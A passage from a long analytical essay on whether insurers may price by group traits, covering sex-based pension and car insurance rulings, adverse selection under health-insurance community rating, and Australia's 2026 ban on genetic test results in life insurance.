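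The Court's reasoning has a weak point. Insurers argued that men and women are not in comparable situations because their expected claims differ, and the judges rejected this by citing the preamble of the law under review. But the legislators who wrote that preamble also wrote the opt-out, which suggests that they thought the situations comparable only where the statistics showed no difference. Kokott's argument addresses the insurers' statistical claim directly, but it has a gap too. Even if habits and working conditions explain much of the difference, sex still predicts claims for an insurer that can't observe them.

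The judgment went further than the American ones because it applied to the insurers themselves. When a European woman retires with a lump sum, insurers on the open market can't offer her a smaller annuity because she is a woman, whereas American insurers usually can.

### How much men's and women's lives overlap

Stevens's point that many women die before the average man led lawyers to argue about how many. Opponents of separate tables took equal numbers of men and women and matched women with men who died at the same age, leaving only a minority unpaired. In 1975 a federal court in Oregon found that only 16% of women outlived their male counterparts. On that count, the other 84% live no longer than the men matched to them, yet under separate tables they all pay for the difference in average lifespan.

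The 84% figure is consistent with everything the insurers said. The matched pairs cancel out, so the whole difference in cost comes from the unmatched 16%. If women live three years longer on average, the unmatched women must outlive the unmatched men by an average of nearly 19 years. The figure also gives little idea of how likely one woman is to outlive one man. If ages at death in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an 84% overlap would mean that a randomly chosen woman would outlive a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. Real ages at death don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the estimate shows that guessing the woman will live longer is more accurate than chance and still often wrong.

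Nobody can tell at 65 which women belong to the 16%. Burger relied on this when he wrote that every woman has the same statistical chance of outliving men. The overlap therefore does not make the higher charge inaccurate, but it shows that sex is a coarse way to sort people, and it weakens the idea that the charge reflects something about each woman who pays it.

### Treating people as individuals

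Stevens held that the law protects individuals rather than classes, but every pension fund has to rely on classes. A fund that uses one table for everybody still predicts how long each member will live from how long other people lived, but it uses a larger class. Under a unisex table, a woman who dies at 67 still loses money, and so does a man who dies at 67.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer generalized this reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all judgment rests on generalization, even when it looks personal. An employer who interviews an applicant, or an insurer who asks about smoking, also relies on how other people with the same answers turned out. Insurers therefore have no purely individual assessment to use instead, and an objection to generalization as such would rule out every decision made under uncertainty. Schauer still thought there can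 be good reason to exclude some traits, race above all, even when the generalization is accurate, because they are so visible and historically charged that people give them more weight than the evidence supports.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *"We Are All Different"* (2011) argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, Arizona's insurers failed to treat their female customers as individuals, because they could have asked about smoking and medical history and did not. The standard would require them to add those questions but not to drop sex. If sex still predicts longevity after accounting for the other answers, ignoring it would treat people less as individuals.

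Benjamin Eidelson argued in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that people shape their own lives by their choices, and that respecting their autonomy means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices and not treating their future conduct as settled by their group. A table that contains only age and sex gives no weight to a woman's choice to smoke for thirty years, although it has affected how long she is likely to live.

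Eidelson's version of the objection is stronger against car insurance than against pensions. Accidents depend partly on how people drive, so an insurer that charges a careful young man more because other young men drive badly is predicting his behaviour from theirs. Age at death depends much less on conduct. If autonomy were the whole objection, the courts would have had a stronger case against high premiums for young men than against low pensions for women, and *Manhart* would be the harder ruling to defend. A new driver also has few past choices for an insurer to weigh. Once he has driven for five years without a claim, there is a strong objection to ignoring that record, but it is again an objection to leaving out evidence.

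Individuality therefore can't by itself justify a ban on sex as a rating factor. The rest of Stevens's argument is a judgment about which classes an employer may use. He nearly said so when he called fairness between classes a matter for the legislature and observed that Congress had already put sex on the same list as race. Marshall made a similar point in *Norris*, noting that some job skills can't be tested in advance either, and an employer still can't use sex or race to predict them. This answers Burger's argument that employers could use sex because they couldn't test for lifespan. Basing the rule on which classes are allowed also leaves age, which Arizona's companies used for everyone, as a legitimate factor for pensions, though it too predicts individual deaths badly.

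This reading fits the law, but it then requires a reason for sex to be on the list. Hellman's objection to race-based life insurance is harder to apply here. Women's longer lives are not the result of injustice, so charging them more for pensions does not compound one in the way that Prudential's prices did. A better argument is that employers had long paid women less because of group averages, and that official use of sex as a predictor, even an accurate one, helps to keep the habit going. Stevens wrote that such practices preserve "traditional assumptions about groups". Powell thought this far-fetched for mortality tables, which reflect recorded deaths and are not insulting. Neither offered evidence about how pension tables affect attitudes.

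### What the rulings changed in pensions

Powell predicted in *Norris* that employers would stop offering annuities, and Arizona already had. After the appeals court upheld women's right to equal annuities, the state discontinued its life annuities. An employee who wanted one had to withdraw the savings, pay income tax on the whole sum and buy an annuity on the open market, most likely at a price based on sex.

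The Society of Actuaries (1985) reported that TIAA and CREF, two linked pension funds for American college staff, began using sex-neutral tables for premiums received on or after 1 August 1983. Two life insurers, Minnesota Mutual and Northwestern National, had offered annuities on equal terms even before the ruling, which counts against the industry's claim that unisex tables were unsound. Men did not leave the Los Angeles fund as predicted. The department had charged men and women equal contributions since 1975 and could not point to any adverse selection by 1978, because few people give up a job over a slightly more expensive pension.

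Powell cited a 1983 Labor Department study that estimated the cost of equalizing benefits. Applying one table to everyone, for future contributions only, would add at least $85 million to $93 million a year. Requiring employers to raise women's benefits to the men's level on future contributions would add $428 million to $676 million a year. Raising benefits on past contributions too would cost $817 million to $1.26 billion a year for 15 to 30 years. The majority on this question, which included O'Connor, limited the ruling to contributions made after the judgment.

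Outside a workplace scheme, people can choose among products, which changes who ends up paying. *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) models a ban on sex-based annuity prices in Britain, where retired people at the time had to turn tax-favoured pension savings into an annuity but could choose the kind. The ban would move money from men to women roughly as the table above suggests if the government made everyone buy one standard contract, but it might move only half as much if insurers could offer a choice of contracts. A contract that pays more in the early years appeals to people who expect to die sooner, and more of them are men. Insurers can therefore separate many of the shorter-lived customers from the longer-lived ones without asking anybody's sex.

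The estimate comes from a model fitted to mortality and purchase data from before any ban, so it is evidence of how insurers could respond, not of how they did respond.

### Car insurance after the European ban

The ruling was expected to hurt women in car insurance, and British insurers warned that young women would pay much more once they were charged the same as young men.

The average gap between what men and women of all ages paid should have narrowed too, but the Guardian later reported that it had widened. Its figures came from a price-comparison website. Such sites record quotes, which may differ from what customers finally pay, and leave out drivers who renew without shopping around. A gap in pounds also grows when all prices rise by the same percentage. If men are quoted £540 and women £500, a 50% increase for everyone widens the gap from £40 to £60, although no insurer has changed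 how it treats either sex.

The gap between men's and women's average premiums can widen even when insurers obey the ban, because the ban covers the use of sex as a factor, not average premiums. Men who drive more miles, own more powerful cars or work in riskier trades still pay more for those reasons. An insurer that can no longer use sex also has a reason to give more weight to the factors it keeps. Some of those factors will then partly replace sex in setting prices, as also happens with credit scores.

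When the judgment came out, Pinsent Masons warned insurers that if they charged builders more because builders crash more often, they might have to justify the higher price as indirect discrimination, since it would fall mostly on men. Pricing on a mere proxy for sex, such as shoe size, would be unlawful.

The European Commission made a similar distinction in guidelines issued in December 2011. Insurers may keep a factor correlated with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. For example, they may charge more for cars with large engines, which more men than women drive, because powerful cars are themselves more dangerous. They may not price car insurance by the driver's height or weight, which predict accidents only because men are on average taller and heavier. Insurers may also continue to record customers' sex for internal purposes such as calculating reserves, because they need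 to know how many men and women they cover even if they charge both the same.

Engine size and body height are easy cases. Occupation is harder, because a builder's job may affect how he drives (long days, early starts, a loaded van) and may also identify him as a man. The guidelines require the insurer to know which of these produces the extra claims, and counting past claims by occupation does not show this. The insurer would have to compare builders with other people of the same sex, but few women are builders.

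From 1985, Montana barred insurers from using sex in any kind of insurance. The ban was in its human rights law rather than its insurance code, which may be why Avraham and colleagues counted no state with a ban in every line. In 2021 the legislature repealed it by an ordinary vote. The EU's legislators could not restore their open-ended exemption that way, because the Court struck it down under the Charter, which ranks above any directive.

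## Health insurance at one price for the sick and the healthy

When the Los Angeles pension fund stopped charging women more, men did not leave, because they would have had to give up their jobs. If a ban on group inference can make a market collapse through adverse selection, it should do so in health insurance, because medical costs vary enormously between people, many people know when they are likely to need treatment, and Americans who buy their own cover can drop it.

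The usual form of the ban is community rating, under which insurers charge everyone in an area the same or nearly the same price, whatever their health. Legislators normally also require them to accept every applicant, since insurers could otherwise turn sick people away. NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, lists seven states that adopted community rating in the 1990s, including New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts.

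### How a single price unravels

Suppose 5,000 people fall into five equal groups. People in group A expect medical bills of $1,000 a year, those in group B $2,000, and so on up to $5,000 in group E. Everyone would pay up to 20% more than their expected bills to avoid the risk. If insurers charge each group its own expected cost, all 5,000 people buy insurance. Now suppose a law requires one price, and the insurer starts by charging the average cost of the whole population, $3,000.

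| Year | Price | Groups that buy | Average cost of the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | C, D, E | $4,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | D, E | $4,500 |
| 3 | $4,500 | D, E | $4,500 |

Groups A and B refuse to pay $3,000 for cover that is worth only $1,200 to A and $2,400 to B. The insurer then loses $1,000 on each remaining customer and raises the price, which drives out group C. The price stops rising at $4,500, because group D will pay up to $4,800. This leaves 3,000 people without insurance they would have bought at a price equal to their own group's cost.

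How many groups leave depends on how much more than their expected bills people will pay to be insured. If they will pay only 10% more, group D leaves too, and group E is left alone at a price of $5,000. If everyone will pay $2,500 more, nobody leaves and the price stays at $3,000.

Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, give the general condition for an insurance pool to survive losing its healthiest customer. The loss raises the price for everyone who stays. If the increase is smaller than the extra amount the next-healthiest customer is willing to pay, the pool settles at a new price. If it is larger, that customer leaves too, and the pool can shrink to nothing, which economists call a death spiral.

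### What Rothschild and Stiglitz showed

In the five-group example, people can only buy the policy or refuse it. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what happens when insurers also compete on how much they cover. In their model, customers know whether they are high-risk or low-risk, but insurers can't tell them apart. A ban on pricing by health puts insurers in a similar position, because they must offer both groups the same terms even if they can tell them apart.

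If every insurer sells the same policy to everyone at the average price, a rival can offer slightly less cover for a noticeably lower price. Low-risk people switch because they seldom claim and so give up little. High-risk people stay because they expect to use the cover. The rival makes a profit, and the other insurers lose money on their remaining high-risk customers. In the model, therefore, no policy that pools both groups can last.

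Two policies can last alongside each other. One gives full cover at a price that matches the high risk. The other has a price that matches the low risk, but it covers too little for high-risk people to want it. Low-risk people end up with less cover than they would buy if there were no high-risk people in the market, and high-risk people gain nothing from the presence of low-risk people. If there are few high-risk people, this pair can't last either, because low-risk people would rather pay slightly more for a fuller policy that both groups share. No shared policy can last, so the market has no equilibrium.

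Customers thus reveal their risk by the policy they pick, as British annuity buyers could when they chose between contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called this screening through self-selection when it explained the economics prize that Stiglitz shared that year.

Where the model has an equilibrium, everyone stays insured but healthy people get too little cover, which is a narrower result than market collapse. The result also depends on what insurers and customers know and disclose. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko returned to the model some forty years later and let both sides choose what to disclose. They found that an equilibrium always exists, in which everyone holds a pooled policy and high-risk people add a second one at a price that matches their own risk.

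### Harvard's most generous plan

Until 1995, Harvard University subsidized generous health plans for its employees. That year it began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee chose, which raised the price of the most generous one by more than $500 a year. Each plan had to accept any employee and charge the sick and the healthy the same price.

Cutler and Reber used the change to measure adverse selection. A plan lost about 2% of its members for each 1% increase in its premium. Healthy employees moved to cheaper plans with a restricted choice of doctors, which raised the average cost of covering those who stayed in the generous plan. Within three years, the generous plan had disappeared.

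The price gap between two such plans depends on how much less the cheaper plan spends on the same person and on how much sicker the generous plan's members are. Cutler and Reber assume that the cheaper plan treats the same person for about nine-tenths of the cost. If the cheaper plan's members would cost $2,000 each in the generous plan, and the generous plan's own members cost $3,500 each, the premiums are $1,800 and $3,500. The cheaper plan's savings on its members account for only $200 of the $1,700 gap. The other $1,500 arises because sicker people chose the generous plan, and this part drives healthy people out of it.

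Cutler and Reber estimated that adverse selection caused a loss equal to 2% to 4% of Harvard's previous spending on insurance. Harvard still saved money, because tougher bargaining and competition cut its premiums by 5% to 8%. But that saving came mostly from insurers' profits, so it did not offset the loss to society as a whole.

This is the clearest death spiral in the evidence, and it happened where switching was easiest. Employees who left the generous plan could join another Harvard plan, so the collapse of one plan is weak evidence of how many people would give up insurance altogether.

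### New York and New Jersey without a mandate

New York adopted community rating in 1993 without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no reform, and Connecticut, which had a milder reform without community rating. They used a national household survey from 1987 to 1996 to track the share of people in small groups, such as the staff of small firms, who had health insurance. The share did not fall in New York relative to either neighbour.

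The kind of insurance did change, as New Yorkers moved from plans that pay any doctor's bills to health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which charge a fixed fee and limit patients to the HMO's doctors. HMOs were growing across the country, but Buchmueller and DiNardo found that they grew significantly faster in New York's small-group and individual markets than in the other two states. This fits Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, which predicts that competition for healthy customers will reduce the amount of cover.

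The survey is limited evidence that community rating is safe. It ends three years after the reform, and it covers small employers, which usually buy insurance for their whole staff. A healthy worker there has less chance to leave than someone who buys alone and can decide each year whether the price is worth it.

From 1993, insurers in New Jersey's individual market had to sell to everyone at one price. Early evaluations were positive, but enrolment fell from 1995 to 2002 while premiums rose quickly. Monheit, Cantor and colleagues (2004), in *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey*, reported that the programme was keeping its high-risk customers and seemed to be heading for collapse.

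Monheit and colleagues did not conclude that community rating was the cause. More people could get insurance through a job in those years, which would have drawn healthy workers out of the individual market in any case. The market was already failing before the reform, and they could not find a suitable state for comparison. In 2005 the Rutgers Center for State Health Policy reported that enrolment had stabilized in 2002, so the predicted collapse had not come.

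Later evidence makes the New York result look less reassuring. Community-rated markets recovered most strongly where states expanded Medicaid, the public programme for poorer people, in ways that enrolled mainly unhealthy adults. New York's recovery was the most striking. If a pool recovers when sick people move to a public programme, the cost of covering them had probably been keeping healthy people out.

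Curto (2022) made a cleaner comparison using the private policies that older Americans buy to fill gaps in Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. She compared people living within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules. In Connecticut, Maine and New York, insurers had to accept everyone at any time and at one price. In six neighbouring states, insurers had to accept people during a first enrolment period and then let them renew. Curto found substantial adverse selection under community rating. Because people in the first three states could also wait until they were ill to buy, her result measures the combined effect of the single price and the duty to accept everyone at any time.

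### Massachusetts adds a mandate

Massachusetts already had community rating when it began to penalize residents for going without health insurance in 2007. This mandate should lower the average cost per customer if the people it brings in are healthier than existing customers, and leave it unchanged if they are equally sick.

Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, found that average costs and premiums in the individual market both fell significantly after the reform. They valued the reduction in adverse selection at 4.1% per person, or $51.1 million a year across the state. Insurers' margins over their costs also shrank.

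A penalty has to be large enough to make the healthiest people buy cover. In the five-group example, group A would pay $3,000 for cover worth $1,200 to them, so only a penalty above $1,800 would keep them in. In a 2013 version of their paper, Hackmann and colleagues estimated that the best penalty was $2,190, which was more than Massachusetts charged and enough to bring almost everyone in. The market as a whole can gain even if the healthiest buyers lose, since they pay more for cover than it is worth to them in order to avoid the penalty.

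### The Affordable Care Act loses two of its supports

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) extended community rating nationwide. Since 2014, insurers that sell to individuals have had to accept every applicant, and they may vary the price by age, area, family size and smoking but not by health. Congress supported the rule with a penalty for going without insurance, tax credits for low- and middle-income buyers, and transfers from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones.

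Congress cut the penalty for going uninsured to zero from 2019, and the market did not unravel. Premium growth was fairly flat for several years, according to *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027* (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026). Fierce Healthcare put the average number of insurers per state at a low of 5.4 in 2018, and the average later rose to a record.

The credits are the likely reason. A buyer who qualifies pays a set share of income for a benchmark plan and the government pays the rest, so the credit rises when insurers raise their prices. In 2025, 92% of buyers received credits and had little new reason to leave when a sicker pool raised prices. The national trend can't isolate the effect of the missing penalty, because Congress enlarged the credits in 2021 and enrolment then climbed to record highs. But the market did not collapse, contrary to the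 simplest version of the argument.

The larger credits expired at the end of 2025. People with incomes above four times the poverty line, $62,600 for a single person, lost their credits, and most others received smaller ones. The table combines figures from *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* and *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment*, both published in 2026 by KFF, an American health research organization. The marketplaces are the official exchanges where people buy these plans.

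| Marketplace plans | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who signed up | 24.3 million | 23.1 million |
| People with paid-up cover in February | 21.8 million | 19.2 million |
| Average monthly payment after credits | $113 | $178 |
| Share choosing a bronze plan (low premium, high deductible) | 30% | 40% |
| Average deductible, which patients pay before cover starts | $2,759 | $3,786 |

The losses continued after February. The whole individual market, including plans sold outside the marketplaces, shrank by 18% between June 2025 and June 2026, from 25.2 million people to 20.5 million, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office had projected a fall of about 20%, a figure quoted in Wakely's *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*

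Price explains the pattern of the fall better than action against fraudulent enrolment, which is the Trump administration's explanation according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Sign-ups fell by 44% among people with incomes between four and five times the poverty line, who had just lost all their credits. They made up 3% of sign-ups in 2025 but 27% of the decline. New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost credits in full, gained 14% in paid-up enrolment, while every other state lost customers. All nine states that offered their own subsidies did better than the national average, although they also run their own marketplaces, which may have helped.

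Most of this fall is not adverse selection. A price rise drives out sick people as well as healthy ones, and the pool gets sicker only if healthy people leave at a higher rate. Sign-ups among people aged 18 to 34, who tend to be healthier, fell by 8%, against about 5% overall. Insurers estimated that a sicker pool added about four percentage points to premiums in 2026 and expected it to add four more in 2027, according to KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026). The median premium rise in 2026 was 20%, so by their estimate selection accounted for about a fifth of it. Insurers have some incentive to estimate high, because they use these figures to justify their prices to regulators.

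The pool is still getting weaker. EconoTimes' *ACA Benchmark Premiums Rise 13% as 2027 Enrollment Opens* (2026) reported that benchmark premiums would be 42% higher in 2027 than in 2025, and that eleven insurers planned to leave at least one state's market while seven planned to enter a new one. Most customers still receive the ordinary credits, which shield them from these increases. People above the income limit do not, so each price rise can lead more of the healthy people among them to drop coverage, as in the five-group example.

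The people who stayed also bought less cover. The average deductible rose by 37%, but it would have risen by 6% if buyers had chosen the same mix of plans as in 2025. The share of people in more generous plans also fell at Harvard and in New York.

### Counting losses instead of customers

Economists usually count a fall in the number of insured people as a failure. In his 2017 book *Loss Coverage*, Guy Thomas, an actuary at the University of Kent, argues that policymakers should instead look at loss coverage, the share of the whole population's expected losses that is insured. A single price can raise this share while reducing the number of people insured.

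Suppose that 800 people have a 1% risk of a £100,000 loss this year and another 200 have a 4% risk. Each group would have 8 losses on average, for a total of 16. In the middle column below, everyone is charged a single price, and some low-risk people go without insurance because of it. In the last column, low-risk people respond to the price much more strongly.

| | Separate prices | One price, weak response | One price, strong response |
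|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a low-risk person | £1,000 | £2,105 | £3,333 |
| Price for a high-risk person | £4,000 | £2,105 | £3,333 |
| Low-risk buyers | 400 | 300 | 50 |
| High-risk buyers | 100 | 175 | 175 |
| People insured | 500 | 475 | 225 |
| Expected losses covered | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 7.5 of 16 |
| Loss coverage | 50% | 62.5% | 47% |

In the middle column there is adverse selection, because 100 low-risk people have left and the price is more than double what low-risk people paid before. But 75 more high-risk people now have cover, and each is four times as likely as a low-risk person to need it. In the last column, so many low-risk people have left that insurance at a single price covers fewer losses than it did at separate prices. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* describes the middle outcome as the right amount of adverse selection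 and the last as too much.

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Premiums equal expected claims in each column, so loss coverage rises exactly when the population spends more in total on insurance. Total spending is £800,000 with separate prices, £1 million in the middle column and £750,000 in the last. If both groups have an elasticity of one, each spends the same amount at any price, and pooling leaves loss coverage unchanged. Pooling raises loss coverage if their shared elasticity is below one and lowers it if their shared elasticity is above one. *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities* gives separate elasticity conditions for the higher and lower risks under which pooling raises loss coverage.

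Harvard's figure of two is well above this threshold, but it measures how readily people switched between plans. People may be slower to give up insurance altogether, since that is a bigger step.

Loss coverage does not count the harm that pooling does to low-risk people. In the middle column, 100 of them go without cover that they would have bought at a price matching their risk, and 300 others pay £1,105 more than their expected losses. Hackmann and colleagues count such effects, because they estimate the gain from what cover is worth to each buyer. Thomas's measure is better suited to a legislator who wants families to have money when a loss occurs, but it does not settle whether low-risk buyers should pay for that.

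### When the argument from adverse selection holds

Adverse selection is a good reason to let insurers use a rating factor when customers know something about their own risk that the price would not otherwise reflect, can stay out of the market, and respond strongly to price. All three conditions held for the generous plan at Harvard. The argument is weaker if customers know no more than the insurer, which is why private knowledge such as a genetic test result matters so much. It does not apply where people cannot opt out, as when a court scores a defendant.

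Governments can change some of these conditions instead of allowing the inference. A mandate makes going without insurance expensive. It must be strong enough to keep the healthiest people insured, and it burdens them most. A subsidy lowers the price customers pay. If the government in the five-group example paid everything above the first $1,000, all five groups would buy, the price would settle at $3,000, and the government would spend $2,000 per person, or $10 million a year. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost that healthy policyholders would otherwise bear alone. This partly answers Commissioner Tarbox's complaint about equal life insurance prices in Massachusetts, that they make one group of customers pay for another's risk.

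Neither measure stops insurers from competing for healthy customers. The life insurers of the 1880s responded to equal prices by keeping their agents away from Black households, and a health insurer can design a plan that sick people will not want. Kong, Layton and Shepard (2023), in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets*, show that even where mandates or subsidies keep people insured, competition for low-cost customers can drive out insurers, in the extreme leaving only one.

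Transfers between insurers reduce the reward for attracting healthy people. Suppose one insurer covers groups A, B and C, at an average cost of $2,000 per customer, and another covers D and E, at $4,500. If the first pays $1,000 per customer into a fund and the second draws $1,500 per customer from it, both can charge $3,000. Cutler and Reber recommended a similar adjustment for employers, who would contribute more for less healthy employees.

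To set these payments, a regulator has to predict each customer's cost from the costs of similar people. The ACA's formula uses age, sex and diagnoses. Under community rating, the government still relies on group inference, but it uses the predictions to pay insurers more for covering sick people rather than to charge sick people higher premiums.

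## Genetic test results in life insurance

A genetic test can give customers the private knowledge that drives adverse selection. A predictive test looks in a healthy person's DNA for variants linked to later disease. Almost everyone who inherits the variant for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, develops it if they live long enough. Harmful variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but some carriers never develop either. If insurers may use the results, carriers pay more, and people who expect this may refuse a test that could save their lives. If insurers may not use them, carriers can buy large policies at a price that doesn't reflect their higher risk.

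### Australia's ban

Australian life insurers could ask for genetic test results until the industry restricted the practice in 2019. Under its moratorium, a company could use a result only if the applicant's total cover exceeded A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness or A$4,000 a month for lost income. According to the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024), critics thought the caps too low for a family with a mortgage and did not trust insurers to police themselves. A company that seriously breached the industry's code could be required to give at most A$100,000 to charity.

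The Australian Parliament replaced the moratorium with a ban that received assent on 8 April 2026 and took effect on 8 October. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) applies to decisions on whether to insure someone, at what price and on what terms. An insurer breaks the law if anyone assessing the applicant's risk sought or used "protected genetic information", even if this did not change the decision. The term covers test results and whether the applicant or a blood relative has taken, plans to take or has been advised to take a test. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction* to its report on the bill explains that an insurer can breach the ban by asking for a complete medical file that might contain such information.

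The Act sets a fine of up to 60 penalty units for the criminal offence and a civil penalty of up to 5,000 units, with a higher civil maximum for companies. A unit has been worth A$364 since July (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Penalty provisions*, 2026), so 60 units come to A$21,840 and 5,000 to A$1.82 million. The financial regulator enforces the ban, and customers can complain to an ombudsman service (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026).

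Applicants may still volunteer a result, but the insurer can use it only with their written consent and only if it does not leave them worse off. Someone whose parent had Huntington's can therefore show a negative test and avoid the surcharge for family history. The Actuaries Institute, Australia's professional body for actuaries, argued in *An Actuarial View* that anyone who volunteered one result should have to disclose them all, so that people could not show only the good ones. The Act does not require this.

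Insurers may also keep using a diagnosis, even if a genetic test helped the doctor make it. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited tendency to colon and other cancers. Insurers may not use a test result that shows Lynch syndrome, but they may use a diagnosis of colon cancer in the same person.

The ban fell short of what some people had asked for in two ways. People who disclosed a bad result before the ban and accepted a higher premium still pay it, because the ban applies to existing policies only when the customer varies them. Jane Tiller, a genomics and law expert at Monash University who campaigned for the ban, told senators that these people had "done the right thing". She and the Australian Human Rights Commission also wanted to stop insurers from guessing a result from someone's medical care, according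 to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key issues*. For example, a healthy 25-year-old who has a breast scan every year quite probably carries a BRCA variant. The Act does not expressly prohibit such proxies, but *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clyde & Co, advises insurers to remove indirect reliance on test results from their pricing models and automated tools.

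The government must review the ban every five years. Reviewers have to consider whether it gives people reasonable certainty and whether it has had unintended consequences.

### Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 is a criminal law that applies beyond insurance. Anyone who requires a genetic test, or disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract can be fined up to C$1 million and imprisoned for up to five years. Quebec's government challenged the Act, arguing that insurance contracts are a provincial matter, and the federal government agreed with Quebec. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act by five votes to four as a valid use of Parliament's criminal law power. The Court was deciding which legislature could pass such a ban, so the ruling did not settle whether genetic pricing is fair.

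Britain relies on an agreement between the government and the insurers' trade association. The UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance* (2025), a review of its sixth version, states that people should not avoid useful tests for fear of losing cover and that insurers should be able to set accurate prices. As a compromise between these aims, life insurers may ask for a predictive test result only for Huntington's disease, and only when the applicant wants more than £500,000 of cover.

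In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. States can go further, and Florida extended the ban on genetic discrimination to all three in 2020. A 2025 bill in the Maryland General Assembly would have barred life insurers from using genetic test results only when the results have no relationship to the cost of insurance. The bill applied the old rule against unfair discrimination to genes, and it would have let an insurer charge a Huntington's carrier more. At an NCOIL committee meeting in February 2026 on a model law for the states, Alex Meixner of the ALS Association, a patients' group, argued for protecting people who have not yet bought life insurance as well as those who might lose it.

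### Whether carriers buy more insurance

The best evidence for the insurers' fear comes from Huntington's disease. In 2010 the economist Emily Oster and colleagues studied ownership of long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home, among Americans at risk of the disease. People with Huntington's often need such care for years. Carriers of the variant were up to five times as likely as the general population to own a policy. Among people who had taken the test, those with the variant were also more likely to own a policy than those without it. This comparison is stronger evidence because both groups had seen the disease in their families. But it rests on a small group, since few people at risk choose to take the test.

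In 2005, Cathleen Zick and colleagues reported a randomized trial that followed 148 healthy people for a year after telling some of them whether they carried a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Those who learned that they carried it were 5.76 times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who received no result. A few people's decisions can produce a ratio that large in such a small trial, but a second trial, published in 2010, also found that carriers bought more of this insurance.

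The same 148 people showed no significant difference in their purchases of life insurance. An earlier study led by Zick found that women who tested positive for a BRCA1 variant did not buy more life insurance either. A plausible reason for the contrast is that long-term care policies pay for the care that Huntington's and Alzheimer's patients need, whereas life insurance benefits the family, and many people already have some through work or a mortgage. The studies of life insurance are too small to rule out an effect, especially on the size of policies, but the strong evidence of adverse selection comes from long-term care insurance, not from the life insurance market that Australia regulated.

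### Whether fear of insurers deters people from testing

The second claim is that the threat of higher premiums deters people from taking genetic tests and joining medical research. Most of the evidence comes from asking people for their reasons, and their answers depend heavily on the question asked.

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 591 people who had signed up for DNA Screen, a Monash pilot that offered young adults preventive testing, but did not take part | 57% gave insurance as a reason |
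| People who declined testing, surveyed by Ovarian Cancer Australia | 26% cited uncertainty about life insurance in 2018, and 13% in 2022 |
| Health practitioners surveyed for Monash's study of the moratorium | 39% had patients who delayed testing, and 18% had patients who declined it |
| People in two studies cited by the Actuaries Institute | 6% and 4% gave insurance as the main reason for declining |

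The first and last rows can both be right, because insurance may be one of several worries for most people but the deciding one for very few. The DNA Screen figure also comes from a survey answered by fewer than 8% of the 7,642 people who signed up and then dropped out. The 338 who mentioned insurance make up 4% of all the dropouts, and nobody knows how many of the others shared their concern.

In a study of families with colorectal cancer in Victoria, the share who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told participants how a result might affect their insurance. This is better evidence than stated reasons because it measures what people decided, but a warning from a researcher may frighten people more than insurers' actual conduct would. Ovarian Cancer Australia's figure halved after the moratorium began, which suggests that rules can reduce fear, but the charity had no comparison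 group, so the figure might have fallen without the moratorium.

Insurers replied that bad results rarely mattered. In 2022 they made more than 200,000 decisions on applications, 1,674 of which involved a genetic test. The result improved the applicant's terms in 231 cases and worsened them in 90. These numbers suggest that many people overestimated the danger, but they leave out people who avoid testing or never apply, so they don't show that the fear was harmless. Some Australians also worried about health insurance, even though the law already forbids health insurers to price by genetic risk. A ban therefore reassures only the people who know about it and believe it.

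The Treasury could not find any research on whether genetic testing had increased in countries that restricted insurers' use of the results. The available evidence indicates that fear about insurance deters some people from being tested, but nobody has measured how many of them get tested because of a ban.

### What a ban costs

The Treasury estimated that adverse selection under a total ban would cost life insurers A$899,588 a year. It based the calculation on Huntington's disease, the condition for which private knowledge is most valuable.

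1. Insurers make about 250,000 decisions a year, and 8.4 people in 100,000 have the disease, so about 21 applicants would be affected.
2. At most 3% of cases have no earlier diagnosis or family history that the insurer could ask about, which leaves 0.63 applicants a year.
3. Each buys twice the median death cover of A$713,959, and the insurer loses the whole amount.

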